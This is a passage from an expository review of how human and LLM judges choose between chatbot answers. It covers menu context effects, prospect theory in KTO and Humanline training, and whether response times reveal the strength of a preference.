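The results went in the direction of the similarity effect. Including the second relative on the menu raised the log-odds of the outsider over the first relative by 0.10 on average, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.16. This would raise the outsider's share of an otherwise even vote between those two answers from 50% to 52.5%. If all three answers had been equally strong and the relatives had been perfect substitutes, like the red and blue buses, the log-odds would have risen by 0.69, the largest shift the bus example would predict. The observed shift was about a seventh of that.

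These figures pool all 200 prompts. When Bakshi and colleagues compared the menus within each prompt, the average shift was only 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. The shift was 0.12 for both GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, with intervals above zero. The estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 were slightly negative, but their intervals included zero.

Pooling prompts can make choices appear to violate Luce's formula even when every judge follows it on every prompt. Suppose half of the prompts ask for code and half for poems. Two versions of one chatbot are good at code and bad at poems, so each has a weight of 4 on code prompts and 1 on poems. The outsider and the unrelated replacement each have a weight of 2 on every prompt. An answer's share is its weight divided by the total weight of all the answers on its menu.

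| Prompts | First version / replacement / outsider | First version / second version / outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 50% / 25% / 25% | 40% / 40% / 20% |
| Poems | 20% / 40% / 40% | 25% / 25% / 50% |
| All prompts | 35% / 32.5% / 32.5% | 32.5% / 32.5% / 35% |

On both menus, the first version gets twice as many votes as the outsider on code prompts and half as many on poems. But over all prompts, the first version leads on one menu and the outsider leads on the other, a shift of 0.15 in the log-odds. This happens because the second version takes a larger share of the votes on code prompts, where the first version gets most of its support, than on poems.

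In the real data, related models do tend to succeed on the same prompts. The correlation between two models' win rates across prompts in the judges' paired comparisons was 0.35 for different versions of a model, 0.27 for different sizes, and 0.09 for unrelated models. Some of the shift seen when prompts are pooled therefore probably comes from the mix of prompts. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues propose learning correlations from choices among three options. A developer who applied this method to whole chatbots, pooling all prompts, could find correlations that reveal little about how people choose between two answers to one prompt.

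The judges' choices are also evidence against the nested logit model, which uses the same parameter for pairs and larger menus. For three of the four judges, the model with its parameter fitted to pairs predicted choices among three answers less accurately than Luce's formula did. A developer who uses the model for larger menus may therefore get poor predictions, even if it fits Arena's votes on pairs.

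Bakshi and colleagues included no deliberately inferior answers, so they did not test for attraction. Valkanova and Yordanov tested for it by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between job candidates described by years of experience or educational degrees. In one example, the first nurse had three years' experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and the second had the reverse. The decoy had two and five years, one year less in each area than the first nurse, who was the target. Across six occupations, decoys made both models more likely to choose the target, except when GPT-4 was choosing a mechanical engineer. Even then, the effect appeared when the decoy had the same degree as the target. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect.

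Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) got a different result with short verbal options in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*. They tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability to each option on a list, on tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic. Adding a label similar to the leading wrong one raised the log-odds of the right label over that wrong one by 0.10, whereas an attraction effect would have lowered them. When the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong one, the right label's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, while Luce's formula predicted a fall to about 49%.

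This contrast resembles the human pattern of attraction effects with numbers and similarity effects with words. But the format may not be the reason for the difference, because the studies used different models and tasks, and Jev's task was to choose the correct label rather than a preferred answer.

Rajput and colleagues removed the dependence on the menu almost entirely by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but this method picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. The usual kind of reward model also scores each answer separately, so it can't represent a context effect. If the human choices used to train it contain one, the effect will distort the scores.

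A judgment can also depend on whether the judge sees another answer at all. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers that language models had already judged and rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The models then reversed their preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when they scored each answer on its own. This suggests that models can give more weight to style when they compare answers directly. It doesn't prove that separate scoring is better, because separate scores may also respond less to real improvements.

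### Menus judged by people

Evidence from people is more limited. In PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined for inconsistency, 1,396 people opened conversations with a prompt, then rated up to four answers of about 50 words each, shown on one screen. The platform drew the models at random from a set of 21, so whether someone saw two related models together was also random. Bakshi and colleagues used 7,990 of these opening turns and treated the highest-rated answer as the person's choice.

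They again tested whether an outsider did better against one model when a relative of that model was also on the screen. The table gives the change in log-odds, with positive numbers in the direction of the similarity effect.

| Relation | Change in log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | 0.17 | −0.06 to 0.39 |
| Two sizes from one generation | −0.03 | −0.19 to 0.11 |
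| Same company, different generations | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.16 |

The only clear case was Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, with a change of 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). In an otherwise even contest, this would raise the outsider's share from 50% to about 60%. The dataset contains only two pairs of versions, so this result may reflect those two Claude models more than versions in general. The two models were unusually alike and gave exactly the same text in 25 menus. One clear result among several comparisons could also be partly luck.

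People's ratings of related models tended to rise and fall together. After adjusting for each model's average rating, the correlation between two ratings on the same screen was 0.50 for versions and 0.14 for unrelated models. If ratings were normally distributed with these correlations, the expected shift for versions would be 0.20. The observed shift was 0.22 after the researchers excluded screens where two answers tied for the highest rating. Correlated noise could therefore explain the result without any change in how people valued the other answers.

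The mix of prompts could also explain it. People wrote their own prompts, so the analysis had to pool choices across different prompts. If Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 did well on the same prompts, the odds would shift as in the example of code and poems, even if no single choice depended on the menu.

PRISM contains no planned decoys, so it can't show whether the attraction effect occurs when people read chatbot answers. In a direct test, researchers would take two good answers to the same prompt, write a clearly worse copy of one, and randomly decide who sees the copy. If people chose the original more often when the copy was present, neither the mix of prompts nor differences between people could be the cause, because a copy that never makes the original more likely to be chosen, for any prompt or person, can't raise its average share of choices.

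Such a test would be practical if the effect were as large as it was for beer and cars. A researcher would need about 480 independent choices on each menu to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 59%. Detecting a rise of 2.5 points would take about 6,300 on each.

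## Does prospect theory describe people who rate chatbots?

A person who reads only one chatbot answer may still compare it with something, such as the answer they expected. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes judgements of this kind. They developed it for gambles with money, but Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it in *KTO* to design a method for training chatbots. The method worked well, but that alone doesn't show that annotators feel about answers the way gamblers feel about money.

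### Gains, losses and probabilities

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as the money they have now. They show diminishing sensitivity, so an extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from that point. They are also loss-averse, meaning a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman asked people what sure amount they considered as good as a gamble. For the typical participant, a gain of *x* dollars had the value *x*^0.88, and a loss of *x* dollars had the value −2.25 · *x*^0.88.

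A gain of $100 is therefore worth about +58, and a loss of $100 about −129. Doubling the gain to $200 adds only 48. Someone with these values who gives heads and tails equal weight would refuse to bet $100 on a coin flip unless the prize was at least $251.

The theory also says that people distort probabilities. A common formula turns a probability *p* into

*p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is below 1 for most people. If γ is 0.6, a 1% chance counts as nearly 6%, and a 99% chance counts as only 91%. When a gamble has several prizes, the formula applies to the chance of winning at least a given amount. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, give the example of a gamble with a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of winning $100. The chance of at least $100 is 20%, which counts as 26% when γ is 0.6. The chance of at least $50 is 80%, which counts as 60%.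 That leaves a weight of 34% for the $50 prize, far below its real probability, while the larger prize gets more weight than it should.

### How the theory fares with other gambles

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 results have held up well. In 2020, researchers put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The pooled answers agreed with the original results on 16 of the 17, though most effects were smaller. But the questions tested patterns such as a preference for sure gains, and were not designed to estimate how much more a loss counts than a gain.

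Estimates of that loss factor vary widely. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) summarises three analyses of earlier experiments. Brown and colleagues found an average factor of 1.96 across 150 studies, while Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 across 17. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data and got only 1.07 for gambles with equally large gains and losses, which is not clearly different from 1, the value for no loss aversion. With a factor of 1.07, a prize of $108 would persuade someone to risk $100 on a coin flip.

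Prospect theory also predicts choices only slightly better than older theories. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles and used neural networks to find the best curves each theory allows. Expected utility theory, which has a curve for money but uses the stated probabilities unchanged, predicted the majority's choice for 81.4% of pairs. Adding a curve for probabilities, as prospect theory does, raised this to 82.3%, and that curve distorted probabilities much less than usual. A network that let the value of one gamble depend on the other reached 84.8%.

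A simpler model with two curves for money did almost as well, at 84.2%. Only one of its curves was clearly loss-averse, and the mix of the two depended on the gambles being compared. Loss aversion may therefore be strong for some gambles and weak for others.

A rival model called BEAST has done better than prospect theory in prediction competitions. It combines a gamble's average payoff with simulations of how the choice might turn out. An early draft of *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) compared the models on 48 new problems and found that BEAST had about half the squared error of the best version of prospect theory. The published paper (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a combination of BEAST and machine learning beat dozens of behavioural models, as well as neural networks trained on large datasets.

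The ranking depends on the test, however. Agassi and Plonsky point out in *Beyond analytic bounds* that He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 published models in 2022 and found that a version of prospect theory best predicted individual people's choices. This held both for gambles with only gains and for gambles that mixed gains and losses.

Chatbot answers also lack the stated payoffs and probabilities that all these models use. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) comes a little closer to chatbot feedback because it replaced the numbers with verbal descriptions, for example describing an option as consistent, with no surprisingly high rewards. Machine learning without behavioural theory predicted these choices better than models built on theory, the reverse of the usual result for lotteries described with numbers.

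### Noisier choices online

A model of how people choose between gambles can fail on new data even when the gambles are of the same kind. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on choices from laboratories at two Israeli universities. Its squared error was 0.0053 on new laboratory problems and 0.0277 on problems from the online dataset that Peterson and colleagues helped build. Networks trained on the online data also predicted the laboratory choices less accurately than the online ones.

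The difference was greatest in pairs where one gamble was plainly better, meaning it gave at least as good a chance as the other of reaching any given amount. For 95% of these pairs, between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants chose the better gamble, compared with 62% to 97% of online participants.

Thomas and colleagues could explain much of this by adding noise to the laboratory model. They treated 27.6% of online participants as guessing and multiplied everyone else's log-odds by 0.62. If 95% of people in the laboratory choose a gamble, the adjusted model predicts that 86% of the online participants who aren't guessing will choose it, and 76% of online participants overall. It cut the error on the online test problems from 2.77 to 1.53. Other kinds of carelessness could produce similar percentages, so this improvement doesn't prove that a quarter of the participants guessed.

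Many annotators also work online for a wage. Even if prospect theory described them, a developer couldn't safely take the amount of noise or the loss factor from a laboratory study.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also works without a separate reward model, but it trains on single answers labelled good or bad. This makes it suitable for the thumbs up and thumbs down ratings that companies collect from users.

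Training starts with two identical copies of a chatbot and changes only one of them. Each labelled answer gets a number *r*, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the changed copy is to write that answer than the unchanged one. An *r* of 10 means the answer is about 22,000 times more likely, but a 200-word answer reaches that value if each word becomes only about 5% more likely.

The reference point *z* is the average *r* of the answers the changed copy would write, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two copies. Calculating it exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch and averaging *r* over these pairs, counting a negative average as zero.

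An answer is above the reference point if *r* is greater than *z*. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the 1992 curve, whose exponent made training numerically unstable, with the logistic curve. The value of a good answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(*r* − *z*))),

and for a bad answer the sign of *r* − *z* is reversed. The number β sets how quickly the curve flattens. With β at 0.1, a good answer has a value of 0.50 at the reference point, 0.73 when it is 10 units above and 0.27 when it is 10 units below. Training increases these values by making good answers likelier and bad ones less likely.

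KTO replaces the loss factor of 2.25 with two weights, one for answers labeled good and one for answers labeled bad. Both are 1 by default, so KTO normally has no loss aversion. In the example, moving 10 units up raises the value by 0.23, and moving 10 units down lowers it by the same amount. Changing the weights would not reproduce loss aversion exactly, because they depend on an answer's label rather than on whether it is above or below the reference point.

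KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and a curve that flattens in both directions. But it defines gains and losses as changes in a chatbot's probabilities, which annotators never see. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer relative to everything else the chatbot might have written.

Most public feedback datasets contain pairs of replies, so the researchers labelled every preferred reply good and every rejected reply bad, an assumption they call naive. KTO still did as well as DPO or better on most tests. In one test, annotators preferred the KTO chatbot's reply to one from an existing dataset 73% of the time, and the DPO chatbot's reply 62% of the time, with 214 comparisons for each. KTO also matched DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good replies and gave the remaining ones more weight.

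### Why good training results say little about annotators

If KTO worked because annotators are loss-averse, weighting losses more heavily than gains should improve its results. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained chatbots on the UltraFeedback dataset with different weights and curves. The table gives the percentage of questions each chatbot answered correctly in two tests.

| Training method | School maths (GSM8K) | Difficult reasoning (BBH) |
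|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO with default settings | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Bad answers weighted twice as much as good ones | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Good answers weighted twice as much as bad ones | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| DPO's curve instead of the logistic curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |

Doubling the weight of bad answers, which roughly matches the 1992 loss factor, lowered both scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, but they suggest giving bad answers more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic replies.

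DPO's curve is the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability. If the losing answer is the reference point, the value of the winning answer depends on how far its score is above or below the loser's. Starting from equal scores, a gain of one unit adds 0.38 to this value, while a loss of one unit subtracts 0.62, so the curve is loss-averse by a factor of about 1.6 at this distance. But the Bradley-Terry model can be derived from random noise in people's choices, without any assumption about how they feel about losses. Finding such a curve in a successful training method is therefore not evidence that annotators are loss-averse. Putting this curve into KTO also removed most of KTO's advantage over DPO in the table.

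The results support the logistic curve better than they support loss aversion. But the curve could help for statistical reasons. Training gives the most weight to answers near the reference point and almost none to those far away. With β at 0.1, an answer 50 units away gets less than 3% of the maximum weight. If the chatbot has become very unlikely to write an answer labelled good, the label may be wrong, and KTO gives that answer little weight. KTO may also give too little weight to correct labels that are hard to learn from.

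A psychological explanation is even less likely in this experiment because language models, not people, supplied the UltraFeedback labels. Language models don't reliably share human attitudes to losses. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated their loss factors at between 0.88 and 1.59. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that loss aversion was unstable and that prospect theory did not fit every model.

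Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from the one for text, and they leave the right function for language as an open question.

### Humanline and probability weighting

KTO leaves out probability weighting because people never see the chances of all the answers a chatbot might give. Liu and colleagues restore it by assuming that people overestimate how often a chatbot gives extremely good or bad answers, just as they overweight the extreme prizes in a gamble. They then prove that clipping, which some popular training methods use to prevent unstable updates, is a special case of choosing training data to imitate this distortion.

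Their method, Humanline, makes two changes to DPO, KTO or a similar method called GRPO. First, it clips the data more thoroughly. For each word or part of a word, training compares its probability under the changing chatbot with its probability under the reference copy, and Humanline keeps this ratio between 0.22 and 4.48. Second, it regularly updates the reference copy to a recent version of the changing chatbot instead of keeping the original.

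Liu and colleagues also found a limit to KTO's early success. Ethayarajh and colleagues had trained models with both KTO and DPO on fixed sets of answers. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow instructions, KTO, DPO and GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with fresh answers from the chatbot itself as with fixed answers. With the Humanline changes, all three did about as well on fixed answers as on fresh ones, provided the fixed answers were good enough.

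Updating the reference copy produced most of the improvement, but closing the gap completely also required clipping. Liu and colleagues justify the updates by saying that the standard for judging a chatbot changes as it improves. This argument concerns reference points, so by their own account probability weighting explains only the smaller part of the gain. A reward model scored the training answers and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so the experiment didn't measure how people perceive a chatbot's range of answers.

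Humanline also helped with maths, where the rewards depended on correctness and formatting. A small chatbot that generated new training answers 64 times less often than usual still solved 59.3% of test problems, the same as with ordinary training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human utility seems irrelevant to mathematical correctness, but suggest that perceptual biases may matter because the reasoning is written in human language. A simpler explanation may be that Humanline makes training on old answers more stable. The researchers also say they have assumed but not shown that the theory extends from money to chatbot answers.

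### Measuring loss aversion directly

Ordinary pairwise votes can't show whether annotators are loss-averse. If people judge all answers against one fixed reference point, the values they assign can serve as Bradley-Terry scores. Loss aversion would widen the gaps between answers below the reference point, but the product rule would still hold. An analyst who saw only the votes could just as well conclude that those answers differed more in quality.

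Chen and colleagues found that Arena visitors rejected both answers more often over time, which is consistent with a reference point that rises as people get used to better chatbots. But a rising reference point is different from loss aversion, which concerns how much falling short of the reference point matters compared with exceeding it.

A direct test would have to control what people start with and offer them equally large gains and losses. Suppose a chatbot drafts a good, a middling and a poor version of an email that will be sent under the participant's name. An email avoids the problem that people already have an ordinary answer once they have read it. When other people compare the drafts, they prefer the good one to the middling one 70% of the time, and the middling one to the poor one 70% of the time, so both gaps are 0.85 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

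The participant reads all three drafts and starts with the middling one. They can keep it or accept a coin flip between the other two. If gains and losses count equally, about half of participants should accept. If losses count 2.25 times as much, the coin flip is worth

0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 0.85 = −0.53

compared with keeping the draft, and the logistic formula predicts that 37% will accept. With a factor of 1.31, it predicts 47%. A researcher would need about 115 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect, but about 1,800 for the smaller one.

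Some people would refuse the coin flip because they dislike uncertainty, so a second group should choose between the middling draft and the same flip without being given a draft first. If this group accepts the flip more often, the starting point matters, though people who start with a draft may also keep it to avoid making a decision.

Nobody appears to have published such a test on annotators, and recent studies have mostly tested language models on gambles. Even if people are loss averse when choosing drafts of their own emails, annotators might not be, because they earn the same wage whichever answer they prefer. The researcher could check this by repeating the test with annotators choosing drafts for somebody else.

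## Do response times show how strong a preference is?

In the most direct test so far, the time people took to choose between chatbot answers was no more useful than random numbers. The choice models discussed so far use only which answer a person picks, but response time may also be informative, because people tend to choose quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when two are close. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 as a theory of memory retrieval, expresses this pattern as a formula. If the model holds for chatbot answers, developers could learn how strong a preference is by timing the vote.

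### From evidence to a choice

In this model, a person comparing A and B gathers noisy evidence about which is better. The running total of evidence starts at zero and rises when the evidence favours A. At every moment it moves by a steady amount plus random noise. The steady amount, called the drift, is how much more the person likes A than B. The person picks A if the total reaches the upper boundary first and B if it reaches the lower boundary first. The two boundaries are the same distance from zero, and that distance is larger for a more cautious person.

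Let *v* be the drift and *h* the distance to each boundary, and let the noise have a variance of 1 per unit of time. If *E* is the evidence so far, the average of exp(−2*vE*) stays at 1 throughout, because the drift pulls it down exactly as fast as the noise pushes it up. At the moment of choice, this quantity equals exp(−2*vh*) if the person picks A, which happens with probability *p*, and exp(2*vh*) if they pick B. So

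*p* · exp(−2*vh*) + (1 − *p*) · exp(2*vh*) = 1,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*hv*)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 2*hv*. An analyst who ignored the times would see votes that fit it perfectly.

The average evidence at the moment of choice equals the drift *v* multiplied by the mean time. It also equals *h*(2*p* − 1), because the total ends at either *h* or −*h*. The mean time is therefore *h*(2*p* − 1)/*v*. The table gives some results for a boundary of 1, with time in arbitrary units.

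| Drift | Chance of picking A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Individual response times vary widely around these means, with a standard deviation of 0.74 for a drift of 0.5 and 0.43 for a drift of 1.5. A single quick vote is therefore weak evidence of a strong preference.

A slow vote may also come from a careful person. Someone with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1 picks A 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units on average. Someone whose preference is half as strong (a drift of 0.5) and whose boundary is 2 also picks A 88% of the time, but takes 3.05 units. With enough repeats of the same choice, response times would separate the two people. The log-odds depend on the drift multiplied by the boundary, and the average choice (counting A as 1 and B as −1) divided by the mean time equals the drift divided by the boundary.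 The drift and boundary can be calculated from that product and ratio.

### Why the times are attractive

Response times are very easy to collect. According to *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), even experiments not designed to study timing often have time stamps. Annotators also don't have to answer an extra question about how strongly they feel.

Response times should help most when nearly everyone votes the same way. In the table, doubling the drift from 1.5 to 3 moves the vote by less than five percentage points but cuts the mean time almost in half. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices look alike, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one. In the paper's experiments, response times added little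 when preferences were weak, but they didn't make the results worse.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove a more general version for scores that are weighted sums of known features. As the true score gaps grow, the error of an estimate from votes alone grows exponentially, while the error of their estimate from votes and times grows far more slowly. Their method doesn't need repeated votes on the same pair, which suits reward modelling. But they tested it on synthetic and partly synthetic data, and they note that when the options are written text, the time people need to take them in may depend on that text.

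Real response times have helped predict simpler choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food at random from the pair they chose. Given 16 choices from people it had not been trained on, their model correctly predicted other choices by those people 63.1% of the time without response times and 70.5% with them. The method is meant for chatbot feedback, but the researchers warn that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

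### One vote each from people who differ

Response times might also reveal people's average utility when their preferences differ, which votes alone cannot do. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled votes from such a group ranks options by Borda count, which may not match the ranking by average utility. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that adding response times makes it possible to recover average utility, even if every annotator is anonymous and votes only once.

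The earlier 70/30 example shows why. With a boundary of 1, the score gap is twice the drift. The majority gain one unit of utility from A, so they have a drift of 0.5 towards A, and the minority lose three, so they have a drift of 1.5 towards B. A wins 53% of the votes although B is better on average. But votes for A take 0.92 units of time on average and votes for B take 0.73, because many of the votes for B come from the minority, who decide quickly. If everyone had the same drift, the two averages would be equal, since in this model a person's time doesn't depend on which boundary they reach.

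Echenique and colleagues' method counts a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1, multiplies each vote by a weight that depends on its response time, and averages the results. With a boundary of 1, a vote gets a weight of 4.0 if it took 0.2 units of time, 1.0 if it took 0.5, 0.16 if it took 1, and almost nothing if it took 2. With enough votes, the average approaches the population's average drift, whatever mix of preferences people have. In the example, it approaches −0.1, which correctly favours B.

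The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary. Developers wouldn't know where it is, so the method estimates it from the quickest votes, whose times depend mostly on the distance to the boundary. If people's boundaries differ, the estimate approaches the lowest one in the population, and the method would then apply the least careful annotators' boundary to everyone's times. An accidental click could also lower the estimate, and it would get a large weight because it was so quick. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating separate boundaries for different tasks, screens or groups of annotators, which helps only if people within each group are about equally cautious.

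The basic method also assumes that people spend all the recorded time deciding. The researchers show how to estimate and subtract a delay that is the same for everyone, but leave varying delays to future work. For long chatbot answers, they suggest treating reading difficulty as another feature that contributes to the drift. This seems unlikely to be enough, because such a feature would push people towards one of the answers, whereas reading a long text can slow a decision without favouring either.

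Their test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year, a task that involved almost no reading. The researchers estimated from each person's own choices how much that person cared about the amount and the delay, and averaged these estimates. They then tried to recover that average from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the method that used response times pointed less than 4 degrees away from that average. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit was already close, at between 6 and 7 degrees away.

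### The test on chatbot answers

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested response times on MultiPref, a public dataset of human comparisons of chatbot answers. The dataset covers 5,323 prompts and 10,461 pairs of answers, judged by 227 annotators. Four people judged each pair, two of whom had a graduate degree in a relevant field. Each annotator also said whether their preference was clear or slight, and the dataset records how long each judgement took.

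Their method assumes only that, among similar votes, quicker ones tend to reflect stronger preferences, so it doesn't depend on the exact formulas of the drift-diffusion model. Suppose an annotator took 40 seconds over one pair of answers and 90 seconds over another pair of about the same length. Training pushes the reward model to score the winner above the loser in both pairs, with a larger gap in the first. A vote with no similar vote to compare it with gets the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With simulated response times, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data.

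For MultiPref, the researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, using one randomly chosen judgement per pair as the label. They repeated this with 30 random splits of the data and four ways of ranking the votes by strength. The table gives the average scores on the RewardBench 2 test.

| How the method ranked votes by strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| No ranking (ordinary Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
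| At random | 47.7% |
| By response time | 47.2% |
| By stated strength, clear or slight | 53.2% |
| By agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both were clearly worse than using no ranking. On held-out MultiPref pairs, however, reward models trained with response times scored 72.4% and those trained with random rankings scored 72.2%, compared with 70.9% for the Bradley-Terry models. The gain therefore came from the change in the training method, not from the response times.

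Agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points and matched the Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Unlike timing, it requires a developer to pay several people to judge each pair. It also measures something different from timing. In the 70/30 population, agreement would be low on the pair that matters most to the minority, but it wouldn't show that they care three times as much.

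Asking people how strongly they feel helped less. The gain of 0.6 points could easily be chance, although a third of the comparisons could not be ranked because they had no partner with a different stated strength. A simpler way to use stated strength is to discard weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, tested models only on the "much better" judgements.

### Why the times failed

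Kaufmann and colleagues compared response times with the length of the texts and with the consensus among the four annotators, which they used as a stand-in for preference strength. For the typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with length but only −0.08 with consensus. The drift-diffusion model predicts a negative correlation with consensus, but this one is tiny.

Differences in speed between annotators explain little of the weak link between response time and consensus. The correlation was −0.05 across the whole dataset, and comparing each annotator only with themselves barely strengthened it. Whether the votes were grouped by annotator, by length or not at all also made little difference to the reward models.

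Reading time is a better explanation. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), the prompt and both answers together averaged 356 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute takes about 90 seconds, while the final decision may take only a few. Suppose that deciding time has a standard deviation of 3 seconds and a correlation of −0.5 with preference strength, and that the rest of the recorded time has a standard deviation of 20 seconds and no relation to strength. Total time would then have a correlation of only −0.07 with strength. The MultiPref result is therefore compatible with a drift-diffusion process that the recorded times are too crude to reveal.

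Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation between response time and consensus from −0.08 to −0.05. Part of the original correlation had come from length itself, because annotators agreed slightly less about longer texts. If length were a good measure of reading time, the comparison should have strengthened the correlation, but length may be a poor measure of how much people read.

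De Langis and colleagues' study gives direct evidence of this. They blurred the text on the screen so that people had to move the mouse over it to read, and recorded the movements. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The annotators often skipped the later parts of answers, especially rejected ones. On average, they skipped 21.7 words in the answers they rejected and 15.6 in those they chose. The researchers suggest that annotators recognise a worse answer early and stop reading it. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people and also found different reading patterns for preferred and rejected answers.

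Stopping early fits the idea that people gather evidence until they have enough. It also means reading and deciding overlap, so a developer can't just subtract reading time from response time. Someone who abandons a terrible answer after two sentences saves reading time because their preference is strong, and subtracting the time needed to read the full text would remove too much. The assumption of a steady drift also looks doubtful, because people get evidence in the order they read the text, and an answer can seem fine until an error in its last line.

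Extra time can also accompany either agreement or disagreement between annotators. In 54% of trials, people returned to a part of the text they had already left, and this rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other. They returned to the chosen answer more often than the rejected one, perhaps to confirm their decision. But switching back and forth between the two answers was more common among annotators who disagreed. Both habits lengthen the total time, though only switching between answers looks like hesitation.

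The researchers found some sign of the expected pattern after adjusting for length. Annotators who disagreed spent 338 milliseconds per word on the answers, compared with 315 for those who agreed. This 7% difference might reflect close decisions, but confusing texts could also produce it. Revealing text with a mouse also slows people down, so the figures may not apply to an ordinary screen.

Kaufmann and colleagues mainly suspect that the form caused the problem. MultiPref's annotators also compared the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons for their preferences. The recorded time covers all of this. Someone with a strong preference might even take longer because they have more to write. The dataset has only one total time per judgement, so nobody can tell how much of the problem came from the form and how much from reading.

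### What a fair test would need

A fair test would record the time of the vote before any other question appears. It would use short answers, so that reading takes up less of the response time. It would also vary the answers' length separately from their quality. Tracking some participants' mouse or eye movements would show what they had read before choosing.

The researcher would also need a measure of preference strength that doesn't depend on response time. Repeated choices provide one, because people with stronger preferences should pick the same answer again more often. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had stated a strong preference and 59% of the time when they had stated a slight one. If people repeated the faster and slower halves of their choices at these same rates, about 310 repeated comparisons would give an 80% chance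 of detecting the difference, assuming each comparison was independent. The researcher would compare each person's response times only with that person's other times, and leave enough days between sessions for people to forget their first choice.

This would show whether quick votes reflect strong preferences, but not whether the drift-diffusion model is right. To test the model, the researcher could ask people to hurry in some sessions and take care in others. Taking care should move the boundary outwards, making choices slower and more consistent, while the estimated drift stays the same. The model also predicts that when someone faces the same choice many times, their less common answer takes as long, on average, as their usual one.

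Echenique and colleagues' method needs a further check, which could follow their experiment with rewards. Each annotator would judge enough pairs for the researcher to estimate that person's preferences. The researcher would then remove the names, keep one timed vote from each person, and see whether using the times brings the estimate closer to the true average. This would take many annotators, since each contributes only one vote. Some of them should be hasty, because the method is most likely to fail when people differ in how carefully they decide.

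## How fatigue, order and screen design change the answers

Most choice models don't account for the order of an annotator's votes or the side of the screen each answer appears on. But people may tire during a session, favour one side, or prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted. An analyst can adjust for some of these influences with a covariate, a measured feature added to the formula so that its effect is separated from the scores. A covariate can't correct for influences that change what people are judging.

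### How fatigue enters a choice model

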